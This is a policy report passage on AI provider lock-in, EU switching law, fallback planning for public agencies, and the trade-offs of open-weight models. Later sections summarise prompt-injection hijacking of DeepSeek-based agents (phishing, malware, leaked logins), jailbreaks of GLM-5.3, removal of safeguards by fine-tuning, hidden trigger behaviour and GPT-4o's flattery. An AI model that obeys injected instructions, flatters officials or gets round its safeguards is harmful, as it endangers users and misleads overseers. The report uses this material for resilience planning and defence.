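In the United States, service quality seems to have mattered more than size. Chen and colleagues found that Verizon and AT&T cut their prices by almost the same percentage after portability. Verizon, which had the best service ratings, gained an average of 1.3 percentage points of market share across 25 cities, while AT&T, which had the worst, lost 4.2 points. Some AT&T customers had apparently put up with poor service to keep their numbers. This resembles the earlier example of agencies moving to the best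 model once switching is free, but far fewer customers moved. Chen and colleagues followed the market for only seven months after portability, so they could have missed slower changes.

A government that wants to reduce correlated failure cannot judge a portability rule by prices or switching rates, because Hong Kong may have had lower prices and higher concentration at the same time.

### What happens when a network fails

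Number portability and interconnection do little for customers whose carrier has just failed. Interconnection lets customers of other carriers keep calling each other, but they can't reach anyone on the failed network. Moving a number normally requires the old carrier to confirm the request, which it may be unable to do during an outage.

*Emergency roaming*, in which a phone uses a rival's network while its own is down, is closer to a fallback, but it is hard to improvise. On 8 July 2022, a faulty update to the core of Rogers' network cut off more than 12 million customers in Canada for about a day. Two rivals, Bell and Telus, offered to help, but Rogers later told the regulator that it could not move its mobile customers to their networks because it had lost access to its own customer databases. It added that no rival could have handled the sudden extra traffic from more than 10 million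 phones.

Many Rogers customers could not call the emergency services. A phone that has lost its own network normally uses any available network for an emergency call. But Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. An automatic fallback for an AI service could fail in the same way if it switches only when the provider stops responding, because a model that has started to flatter everyone still responds.

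Two months after the outage, Canada's main carriers agreed to provide emergency roaming for each other. In the United States, a 2022 FCC rule requires mobile carriers to arrange disaster roaming in advance and to test it.

Such agreements work only if the other networks have spare capacity. Suppose three equal carriers each use 80% of their capacity at the busiest hour. If one fails and its traffic divides equally, each of the other two needs 120% of its capacity. With five carriers, also at 80%, the remaining four need exactly 100%. *n* equal carriers can cover the loss of one only if each normally uses no more than 1 − 1/*n* of its capacity. The same arithmetic applies to AI providers' computers, so providers in a more concentrated market must keep a larger share of their capacity spare for fallbacks to work. Carriers can also ration capacity, for example by carrying calls but not video.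 Public bodies could similarly agree to put urgent benefits letters before routine drafting when AI capacity is short.

### What carries over to AI

A phone number works on any network, and a call is much the same whichever company carries it. With an AI model, the product is the model's behaviour, which a customer cannot transfer to another provider. An agency that switches can already take its prompts and test cases with it, but the new model may interpret the same letter differently.

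A common format for requests would therefore remove only a small part of the switching cost. In the example of the agency with 30 workflows, moving was still not worthwhile when rewriting took half as long.

Customers can also judge a phone network more easily than an AI model. The American networks differed in quality, and people noticed when their calls dropped. In the earlier example, the benefits helpline misinformed a woman, who did not learn of the mistake for four months. Making it easier to switch providers does little about faults that take so long to notice.

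Interconnection is a poor guide for a different reason. A phone is more useful when it can reach more people, so a small carrier needs access to the large networks. A tax office gains little from a hospital's use of the same model, so a small AI provider does not face the same barrier. Hong Kong's experience is also weak evidence about whether agencies would concentrate on one model, because it depended on cheap calls within each network. The movement from AT&T to Verizon is a better comparison.

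Deadlines like those for transferring phone numbers can also apply to AI, but only to the provider's share of the work. A rule could give the old provider five days to hand over stored conversations, settings and records of unfinished cases. It could not shorten the agency's retesting, which takes 90 staff-weeks in the example, or 18 weeks for a team of five. The provider would also have to keep the old model running until the tests were finished, whereas a phone customer needs the old carrier for only a few hours or days.

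Cancellation fees also discourage switching. In the American plans that Chen and colleagues studied, the average fee stayed at about $170 after portability, more than the roughly $130 that the average price cut was worth over a two-year contract. An agency's spending commitment to one cloud host can have the same effect as a cancellation fee.

Telecoms law also offers a model for sharing the cost of switching. The U.S. Code requires an impartial body to administer phone numbers, and requires all carriers to pay for portability on terms that do not favour any of them. A similar body for AI could maintain common request formats and a library of test cases for public services, with every provider contributing. Agencies that switch would then not have to pay the full cost of a move that also protects others. But if every agency relied on the same tests, they might all miss the same fault or choose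 the same model, so each should also keep some tests drawn from its own cases.

The duty to give notice of changes could also be useful for AI, since OpenAI did not announce the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It would be harder to enforce than in telecoms. Engineers can list the technical changes that would stop two phone networks from connecting, but an AI provider may not know which changes to a model will alter its answers in ways that matter to a clinic. A simpler rule would require notice of every change to the weights, standing instructions or filters, and let deployers decide what to retest.

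Portability can also hide information. Buehler and Haucap (2004), in *Mobile Number Portability*, pointed out that portable numbers no longer show callers which network they are calling, so carriers can charge more for incoming calls without callers noticing. An interface that lets an agency swap models freely could likewise hide which model produced an answer. The agency could not then tell whether a fault reported elsewhere affected its own service, unless the interface recorded the provider and version with every answer.

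## Portability and interoperability rules for platforms, cloud and AI

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers, much as telecoms law does for phone customers. It applies to "data processing services", a legal term for services ranging from rented servers to finished software delivered over a network, and sets a timetable for leaving a provider.

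### How a customer leaves under the Data Act

A customer that wants to switch must notify its provider, and the contract can require up to two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete its part of the switch, during which it must keep the service running, give reasonable help and protect the data. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request and propose a longer period of up to seven months. The longest timetable it can impose is therefore about nine months. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks it needs. After the transition ends, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

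Until 12 January 2027, a provider can charge for switching, but no more than the switch costs it. After that date, it can't charge for switching at all. In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already stopped charging departing customers to move their data out. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, customers will still owe ordinary fees until the contract ends, and a fixed-term contract can include a proportionate penalty for ending it early.

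Providers can still charge a customer, at cost, for moving data between two services it uses at once. These charges are trivial for text. An agency that sent 25,000 letters a day to a second provider, at 5 kilobytes each, would transfer only 125 megabytes a day.

The strictest technical duty applies to basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks. The old provider must take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve *functional equivalence* on the new service. A recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, describes this as "a materially comparable outcome in response to the same input" for features that both services offer. Providers of other services must offer open interfaces free of charge and follow common European standards once these exist. Until then, they must export the customer's data in a commonly used, machine-readable format.

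There seem to be no published figures on how many customers have used these rights. The enforcement law in Germany, one of the EU's largest markets, took effect only on 30 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

### Whether the rules cover AI models

The Data Act does not mention AI models as a category. Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that a model sold through a metered API is legally like a cloud service, so the Act's switching rules apply to it. But Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the definition of a data processing service as contested, and no court seems to have settled whether it covers AI.

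Gauci's reading is plausible, because the recitals describe on-demand access to shared computing resources, including software, and a model's API fits that description. The provider would then have to publish its interface and export an agency's data. But it would not have to help the agency get comparable answers from a rival's model, because such an API is not basic infrastructure.

Public services may also fall under an exemption for custom-built services. If a ministry hires an integrator to build a claims assistant on a widely sold model, the model's API would stay under the normal rules, but the assistant might count as custom-built. The integrator could then charge for switching and ignore the common standards, provided it told the ministry about the exemption before they signed the contract. None of the switching rules apply to a test version that runs for a limited time, so an agency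 could build up months of prompts and notes in a pilot before it had any right to export them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules. Its Digital Omnibus would exempt two groups of contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching duties. One group covers services that a provider has largely adapted to a customer's needs, and the other covers services from smaller companies. The ban on switching charges would still apply to both, and infrastructure services would not be exempt. A compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, also expressly allowed early-termination penalties.

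Two committees of the European Parliament want to delete the exemptions. According to Simmons & Simmons, they fear that providers would relabel standard products as custom-made. Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) warned in a draft opinion that broad exemptions could weaken portability and leave customers under different switching rules.

The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament had not agreed its own by December, when its negotiations had paused over a split in its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv. The 2023 rules therefore still apply. An agency that signed its first AI contract in 2026 would keep its rights even if the exemptions passed, but one that had added a model to an older, heavily adapted service might lose some of them.

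### The Digital Markets Act and the British cloud decision

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that the Commission designates for particular services. Gatekeepers must let users of those services move their data elsewhere, continuously and in real time. The list of eligible services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but has no separate category for AI models.

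AI features inside a designated service can still come under the DMA. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The regulation that cried wolf* (2025) gives the example of AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search engine. It argues that the DMA's limits on combining personal data from different services also affect how gatekeepers train generative AI. This coverage matters to people who use Google, but does little to help an agency that wants to move a benefits helpline to another model.

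The Commission is also investigating how the DMA should apply to the cloud. In July 2026 it held discussions on interoperability, prices and contract terms, and it plans a final report by May 2027. New duties on cloud hosts could make it easier to use data stored on one host with a model on another.

The DMA's messaging rule shows how slowly a right to connect can take effect. Since March 2024, WhatsApp has had to open its basic chats to rival apps that ask. The first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected in Europe 20 months later, in November 2025, and neither was well known. Rivals do not have to connect, and Signal and Threema, two established apps that promote their privacy, had said they would not. There seem to be no public figures on how many people use the feature.

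In July 2025, the cloud inquiry at Britain's CMA recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would have allowed it to impose binding rules on them. Stan reported a year later that the CMA had opted for voluntary commitments instead, despite finding that both companies had entrenched market power. British agencies therefore have to secure most of their exit rights through their own contracts.

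### What an agency can take with it

The Data Act requires providers to let customers export at least their inputs and outputs, along with the metadata generated by their use of the service. If applied to an AI service, this minimum would include most of what the agency made and exclude everything the provider made.

| Part of the service | Can it move? | Work left after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Case records | Yes | Converting formats |
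| Prompts and tool descriptions | Yes | Rewriting them for the new model |
| Logs of questions and answers | Yes, if someone kept them | Removing personal data that the agency no longer needs |
| Test suites | Yes | Adding cases that expose the new model's errors |
| Fine-tuning examples | Yes | Training and testing again |
| Memory of users | Mostly, as text | Checking that it is accurate and safe to reuse |
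| A fine-tuned closed model | No | Fine-tuning another model |
| The model's learned behaviour | No | Testing how the new model behaves |

Some items, such as a model's written reasoning, are harder to classify. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often show customers only a summary. A provider could argue that the full reasoning is a trade secret, which the Data Act lets it withhold. An agency investigating a wrongly refused claim would then have the question and the answer but not the full reasoning.

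Moving the logs can also carry a fault into the new provider's model. Suppose an agency fine-tunes its new model on 10,000 answers from the old one, to keep the same tone. If the old model flattered officials, the new model would learn to do so too. The agency would have paid for a second provider but lost much of the independence it wanted. Training on answers that staff had written or corrected would be safer.

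### Why the law cannot make two models equivalent

Functional equivalence is a reasonable aim for a rented server because the customer supplies the software, which should give the same result on another company's machine. A model's answers, however, depend on weights that the customer does not have. The old provider cannot change a rival's weights, and the Data Act does not require it to hand over its own. Future standards under the act are meant to address "application behaviour portability", but no file format can make one company's model give the same answers as another's.

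Only giving both providers the same weights would come close to guaranteeing equivalence. But two models that gave the same answer to every letter would also make all the same mistakes, which is the monoculture that a second provider is meant to avoid.

A rule could instead require both models to reach the same standard, such as correctly sorting 97% of letters into urgent and not urgent. If the two models never made the same mistake, they could meet that standard and still disagree on up to 6% of letters. Staff could then find every error by reading the letters on which the models disagreed.

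Portable test suites are more valuable for safety than portable prompts because an agency can run the same tests before it switches models, after each update and on a model it keeps in reserve. The tests can reveal a fault that the agency would otherwise miss, and so give it a reason to leave. They also reduce retesting, which made moving worthwhile for the imaginary agency with 30 workflows.

The tests need enough of the cases that matter. If a suite has 2,000 letters but only 100 urgent ones, a model that finds all 100 could still miss about 3% of urgent letters in use, because a model with that miss rate would get a perfect score about one time in 20. With 300 urgent letters, the figure falls to about 1%. An agency should also keep the expected answers in its own files. If it stores them only in a provider's testing tool, or relies on that provider's model to mark the results, it may lose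 part of the suite when it leaves that provider.

Providers could make switching easier by publishing configurations and adaptation tools, which Xu and colleagues note can let a deployer reuse part of its evaluation system with another model. But in their mathematical model, a law requiring full openness could backfire. If full openness makes a rival too attractive, an incumbent that was charging a low introductory fee can no longer expect to keep the deployer, so it raises the fee at once. The deployer may then adapt the incumbent's model less in the first period, despite having better tools, and this loss can exceed the later gain from easier switching.

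This problem can disappear in the model when deployers can reuse their experience after switching, presumably because the incumbent then has less reason to offer a low fee. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason to start with a narrow rule that protects the agency's own records and tests, without requiring providers to publish everything that might help a rival.

### Voluntary standards

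Providers have adopted some common formats without a law requiring them to. Many accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed for its own API, so a developer can sometimes change provider by editing an address and a model name. OpenAI controls the original format, and competitors decide which parts to copy. Features that only one provider offers, such as a built-in web search or a way of storing conversations on the provider's servers, tend not to be part of the shared format. An agency that relies on those features has to rebuild them when it changes provider.

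Growth in the use of the OpenRouter marketplace shows demand for a common interface. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. This does not show that developers switched models more often, because much of the growth may come from agents, which use many more tokens per task than chatbots.

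The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection between an AI application and outside tools. A tool's server lists what the tool does and what information it needs, and any compatible application can use the tool. A benefits agency could connect its claims database once and keep the connection when it changed models. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. In December 2025 it gave the standard to a new foundation that OpenAI and the payments company Block helped to set up, so no single provider now owns it. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

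MCP does not standardise how a model uses the data it can access. Two models could both follow the protocol, yet one might look up a claimant's record before answering and the other might answer without checking it. The agency would therefore still need to test when each model uses the database and what it does with the result.

Tools for moving memory are simpler. Anthropic's import tool gives the user a prompt that asks another company's chatbot to list what it remembers. The user pastes the prompt into that chatbot, then pastes the answer into Claude. This needs no agreement between the companies, but the old model writes the list and may leave things out or get them wrong. Such gaps and mistakes may be acceptable when the list covers someone's taste in recipes, but an agency handling an open benefits claim should rely on its own case records.

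### Safety costs of easier movement

A protocol that many providers share can fail for all of them at once. In July 2025 the security company JFrog reported a flaw in mcp-remote, a popular program for connecting to tools through MCP. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it, whichever model they were using. Spreading services over several providers does not protect against a flaw in a connecting program that they all use.

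Separate connectors for each provider would limit the reach of a single flaw, but agencies would have more software to maintain and fewer people looking for flaws in each program. A better compromise is to keep the protocol and use several independently written programs that follow it. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that those programs would still share some mistakes, and a flaw in the protocol itself would affect them all. Agencies could limit the damage by giving each tool only the permissions it needs.

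Exported memory creates privacy and security risks. A helpline's notes might record a claimant's illness, debts and violent former partner in one file. The Data Act requires the old provider to protect data during the transfer and to erase them after the retrieval period, but a copy can still reach the wrong recipient. The file might also contain instructions that an attacker hid in a letter, and the new model could follow them. An agency can reduce both risks by exporting only the notes on open cases and treating them as untrusted text until someone has checked them.

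Easy switching may also lead an agency to skip tests. The law firm Heuking (2026) considers 30 days realistic for simple services but not for complex ones. Two months' notice and a 30-day transition give an agency about 13 weeks, while a team of five would need 18 weeks to retest the 30 workflows in the earlier example. But the deadline binds the provider, and the agency can test before it gives notice or use its right to extend the transition. The greater danger is that managers treat the legal deadline as a target. They could avoid this by sending real cases to the new model only after it passes its tests.

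The hardest objection is that these rules could make misuse harder to detect. Providers look for dangerous patterns in a customer's requests, but a person who moves easily between models could ask one for half of a harmful procedure and another for the rest, so neither provider would see the whole procedure. People can already do this by opening two accounts, so a rule that helps agencies move their records adds little to the risk. A duty to serve customers through outside gateways could add more, because the provider might see only the gateway, not the people using it. Gateways could reduce this risk by attaching a stable code to each user's requests without revealing the person's name.

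European law already limits duties to connect in order to protect security. The Data Act does not require a provider to compromise the security of its service. The DMA requires WhatsApp and the apps that connect to it to preserve the level of security, including end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to the companies that carry them. An AI rule could likewise let a provider keep its filters and refuse customers who fail its checks.

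Providers might then use safety as an excuse to keep customers or exclude rivals. One partial solution is to follow the Data Act's approach to delays, under which a provider that says it cannot meet the 30-day limit has to prove it. A provider that refused a connection on safety grounds would have to show a regulator the specific risk and explain why a narrower restriction would not work. It could do so privately, because publishing details of a weak safeguard would help attackers.

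### A rule for resilience

The Data Act's rights depend on a provider that is still operating and able to help. They would have done little for an agency that lost Claude within days of the February order, and they would do little for customers of a bankrupt provider. A rule designed for resilience would require agencies to prepare to leave a provider before they have a reason to, as EU financial firms must already do for suppliers of their critical services.

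Each agency would keep a current copy of its prompts, records and tests outside its provider's control. It would also choose a fallback for each critical service and get security approval for it in advance. The time allowed for switching would depend on how much harm an interruption would cause. A tool that finds letters from people in danger might need to be replaced within hours, perhaps by staff reading the letters, while a tool that drafts routine replies could wait for months.

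The imaginary agency could begin with its five most urgent workflows. Preparing a second provider's model for them would take 25 staff-weeks, with two weeks of rewriting and three of retesting for each workflow. This would cost £50,000, plus £100,000 for accreditation. Preparing all 30 workflows would cost £400,000, including accreditation. Repeating the tests on the five workflows each year would cost £30,000, or £10,000 if reusable tests cut the work from three weeks to one per workflow. These figures exclude the cost of running the second model.

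The agency would also have to practise switching to the fallback. Once a year it could send the fallback a day's real letters, have staff check the answers, and record how long the switch took. This could reveal problems that a written plan would miss, such as the only person with the password having left. The exercise should include a case where the model still responds but has started to give bad advice. The plan therefore needs to specify which test result would trigger a switch and who can order it.

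Agencies would still need to coordinate their choice of fallback. Suppose provider A serves 40% of public services, and B and C serve 30% each. If all of A's customers name B as their fallback and A fails, B's load rises from 30% to 70% of the total. If half of them choose C instead, B and C each rise to 50%. No agency can arrange this split alone, because it does not know what the others have chosen. The rule would therefore have to require agencies to report their fallbacks to one public body with the power to ask some of them to choose again.

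## Open-weight models as a fallback

A second provider can also go bankrupt, retire its model or come under a government order. An agency can keep its own copy of an open-weight model and run it on machines it controls.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, ran such a copy in 2026 to examine GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and installed them on CAISI's cloud servers. They used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory the weights take up. To check the setup, they repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without Z.ai's recommended prompt, so an agency that left the prompt out would underestimate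 the model.

The largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Taboga. Storing them at 8 bits each would fill 20 H200 chips, one of the types CAISI used, and the letters the model has to read would need more memory. The agency also needs to run the fallback outside the cloud service that hosts its main model. If GOV.UK Chat's fallback ran on Amazon's cloud, one Amazon outage could stop both the fallback and the main model.

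The agency should reserve servers in advance. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. An agency that waited for its provider to fail before renting servers might have to compete for them with the provider's other customers.

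The fallback needs its own prompts but should be tested with the same suite as the main model. It also needs regular use, because with only a yearly drill, a broken fallback could go unnoticed for months. A service that reads 25,000 letters a day could send 5% of them, or 1,250, to both models. Staff would discover a broken fallback the same day, and no claimant would depend on the weaker model alone.

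### When to switch

For an outage, the rule can be a time limit. If letters can safely wait six hours and switching takes two, staff should start switching no later than four hours into the outage.

A different rule applies when the main model still responds but has become worse, because switching helps only if the fallback is now better. Suppose the main model normally gets 2% of letters wrong and the fallback gets 4% wrong. The agency should stay with the main model if an update raises its error rate to 3%, but switch if the rate rises to 6%.

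To tell the difference, the agency could test the main model each day on 300 letters drawn at random from a large bank that experts have already marked. The model would normally get about six wrong. If the agency switches whenever the model gets 13 or more wrong, an error rate of 6% would trigger the switch on about nine days in ten. Chance alone would trigger it about three times a year. Requiring two such days in a row would cut false alarms to about one in 40 years, but it would delay the switch, so a real fault would last at least a day longer.

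To catch flattery, the bank should also include pairs of cases that differ only in what the official hopes to hear, like those suggested for the planning office.

### Taking over everything or only the essentials

A full standby takes over all of an agency's work at its normal volume. An essential standby handles only urgent tasks, such as finding letters from people in danger, while routine replies wait.

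Hardware accounts for much of the difference in cost. Suppose a server rents for £20 an hour, or £175,200 a year, and the agency needs six servers for all its work but only one for the urgent part. Keeping a full standby always on would cost £1,051,200 a year. In the earlier example, preventing a 10-day loss of access every five years was worth £40,000 a year, so even the single server would cost too much.

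The agency could rent that server for one day a month, for £5,760 a year, but might not find one available in an emergency. Or five agencies could share a permanent server for £35,040 a year each. If all five use the same main provider, they will need the server on the same day, so it must be able to handle all their urgent work at once.

A standby that covers only essential tasks may also manage with a smaller model. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models of a year or less before (*Open-weight models*). A workstation might therefore be enough to flag urgent letters.

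The disadvantage is that work piles up. If an agency normally writes 1,000 routine replies a day and can manage 1,200 with overtime, a 10-day interruption creates a backlog of 10,000 replies that takes another 50 days to clear.

### Where a lag of some months matters

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests.

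The lag was longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Open-weight models may look better than they are on well-known tests, since developers can prepare for those tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The gap also varies by task, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show.

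| Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| Repairing faults in public software | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (private test) | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| Turning a known software flaw into an attack | 21.4% | 40.7% |

A lag of a few months probably matters little for sorting letters, matching illnesses to a list or summarising notes. Many agencies do not use the newest model anyway. GOV.UK Chat's public record lists a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released seven months after that Claude version. An agency needs to know how the fallback compares with its current model on its own cases.

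The lag matters more for agents that work alone for a long time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, that open models would reach that level about four months later, and that either type would be adequate for shorter tasks. But the estimate is based on the length of tasks that models complete half the time. An agency could not accept that failure rate for benefits claims, and with a higher required success rate, the gap might appear in much shorter tasks.

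Defending computer systems is the clearest case in which a few months matter. NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos for this work in 2026. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on the attack-building test in the table, so a security team that had to fall back on GLM-5.2 would lose much of its ability to tell which flaws are dangerous, with no matching loss for its attackers.

A stored copy also falls further behind as it ages. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. An agency that installed it that day and kept it for a year would then be about 14 months behind.

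### What a stored copy protects against

Once an agency holds a copy of an open-weight model, the provider cannot withdraw it and a foreign government cannot switch it off. An order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 would have no practical effect on weights already stored on a British server.

A government can still forbid its agencies to use their stored copies of a model. President Trump's February order covered only Anthropic, but a similar order could cover stored weights. Mozilla reports that the U.S. government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

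The stored version also never changes without the agency's knowledge. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this among the benefits of open weights, along with private hosting, which keeps claimants' letters away from the provider. But the bugs that degraded Claude in the summer of 2025 were in the machines and software around the model, and an agency that runs its own model has to find and fix such bugs itself. Fixed weights help with this, because a sudden drop in test scores then points to the machines or the software.

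Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model, including its internal workings, without the developer's permission, but they usually cannot see its training data. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases, and none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### Costs to the agency

Some open-weight models have been much easier to attack than closed ones. In September 2025 CAISI, part of NIST, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and NIST published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware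 and gave away users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The US government had a stake in these results. The Commerce Secretary presented them as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's later findings on GLM-5.2 were more favourable. In July 2026 it reported that none of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried had hijacked the model. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

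GLM-5.2's results suggest that training matters more than whether the weights are public, but public weights do give an attacker one lasting advantage. Someone who wants to hide instructions in a letter to a benefits agency can download the agency's fallback model and test thousands of versions of the letter on their own hardware. If they ran that many tests through an API, the provider might notice and close the account.

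A newer version is not always better behaved. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). An agency should therefore run the full test suite on each new version before it replaces the old one.

When an agency stores a copy of an open-weight model, nobody else monitors that copy or repairs it automatically. OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's flattery for all ChatGPT users in about a day. If researchers found a similar fault in GLM-5.2, Z.ai could publish a corrected model, but every agency with the old one would have to hear about the correction, then download, test and install it.

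A model may also have hidden behaviour from its training, such as a habit of approving any claim that contains a certain phrase. Tests are unlikely to include the phrase, and researchers cannot yet rule out such habits by studying the weights. Other biases are easier to find. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The agency can limit the damage from hidden behaviour by letting the fallback read and flag letters but not change records or send messages. Running the model on a machine with no internet connection would also prevent it from sending data out over the internet.

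Staff can lose the skills to run a fallback model, and its instructions can go out of date, even though its weights don't change. The engineer who installed it may leave. If benefit rates change in April and staff update only the main model's prompts, the fallback will use last year's rates when it takes over. Keeping the rules in one file that both models read would prevent that mistake, and processing some letters with the fallback every day would keep staff in practice.

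### Costs of releasing weights

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or strengthen safeguards on copies that others hold. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, which can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

Attackers may not need to go that far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They published their results through Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about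 hacking, but it refused none of CAISI's 10 tasks on building attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

Open-weight models now have considerable hacking ability. Browser developers publish the code for a security fix some time before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks. The US government had restricted Mythos 5 in June, but by November anyone could download a model with comparable skill on those tests.

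Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive further training. Ordinary safety training teaches a model not to reveal what it knows, but the knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents on dangerous biology from the training data, so the models never learned the subject and an attacker would have to teach it to them from scratch. The filtered models resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text, with no loss of general ability.

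Filtering cannot help with models that are already public, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or lets it search for. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because the texts that teach a model to repair software also help it find flaws.

Other defences change a model after its main training to make harmful abilities hard to restore. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) found that these defences weaken as an attacker keeps training. For two of them, RepNoise and TAR, small changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point or prompt format, overturned the conclusions of the original tests. An attacker with the weights can also train past the point where the developer stopped testing, for as long as they can pay for it. Filtering has the same weakness, since a model that resists 10,000 training steps may give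 way after 100,000.

### Storing a model and releasing one

An agency that stores publicly available weights adds almost nothing to the risk that someone will use the model for cyberattacks or to develop weapons. A criminal who wants Kimi K3.1 Pro can download it from the same place as the agency. Fine-tuning a copy on claimants' letters creates a separate privacy risk, because a model can repeat parts of its training data, so the agency should guard that version as confidential data.

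The risk is different when a state pays for a new open-weight model or requires a provider to publish a closed one, because the public then gets weights it did not have before. The main argument against doing so is that a delay gives defenders a head start. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If a law had required Anthropic to publish the weights immediately, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day. Delaying also leaves a government free to release the weights later, whereas a release cannot be undone. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which earns its money mainly from closed models, went much further and called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", as Krywko reports.

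Supporters of release reply that other developers will soon publish similar models anyway. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up so far that restricting Mythos no longer made much difference. Defenders can use the published models too, including those a company would never select as partners. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a group of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. Some of the signatories would profit from selling services around such models.

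The reply is strong for a model that is no more dangerous than those already published, but weak for a more dangerous one, because several months are enough to repair many flaws. A public service doesn't need the more dangerous kind, since a model can flag urgent letters without being able to break into a network. A government could therefore pay for an open-weight model on condition that testers find it no more dangerous than those already public. But models that are good at programming tend to be good at hacking too, so the government would have to be willing to hold back a model it had already paid for.

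### Whether the fallback is independent

A few model families account for most use of open weights. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, calls adoption "brutally concentrated", even though far more developers publish open-weight models than sell leading closed ones. According to Xu and colleagues, Hugging Face has counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek are all Chinese. Amazon's Ergo and OpenAI's gpt-oss are American alternatives. But Meta, whose Llama models many developers had used, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

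Open-weight models with different names can share a base model, so ten agencies could choose ten differently named fallbacks and still all hold versions of Qwen. This would do no harm during an outage, because each agency runs its own copy. But an attacker who found a letter that fooled Qwen might fool all ten. A public body that keeps a register of fallbacks should record each one's base model as well as its name.

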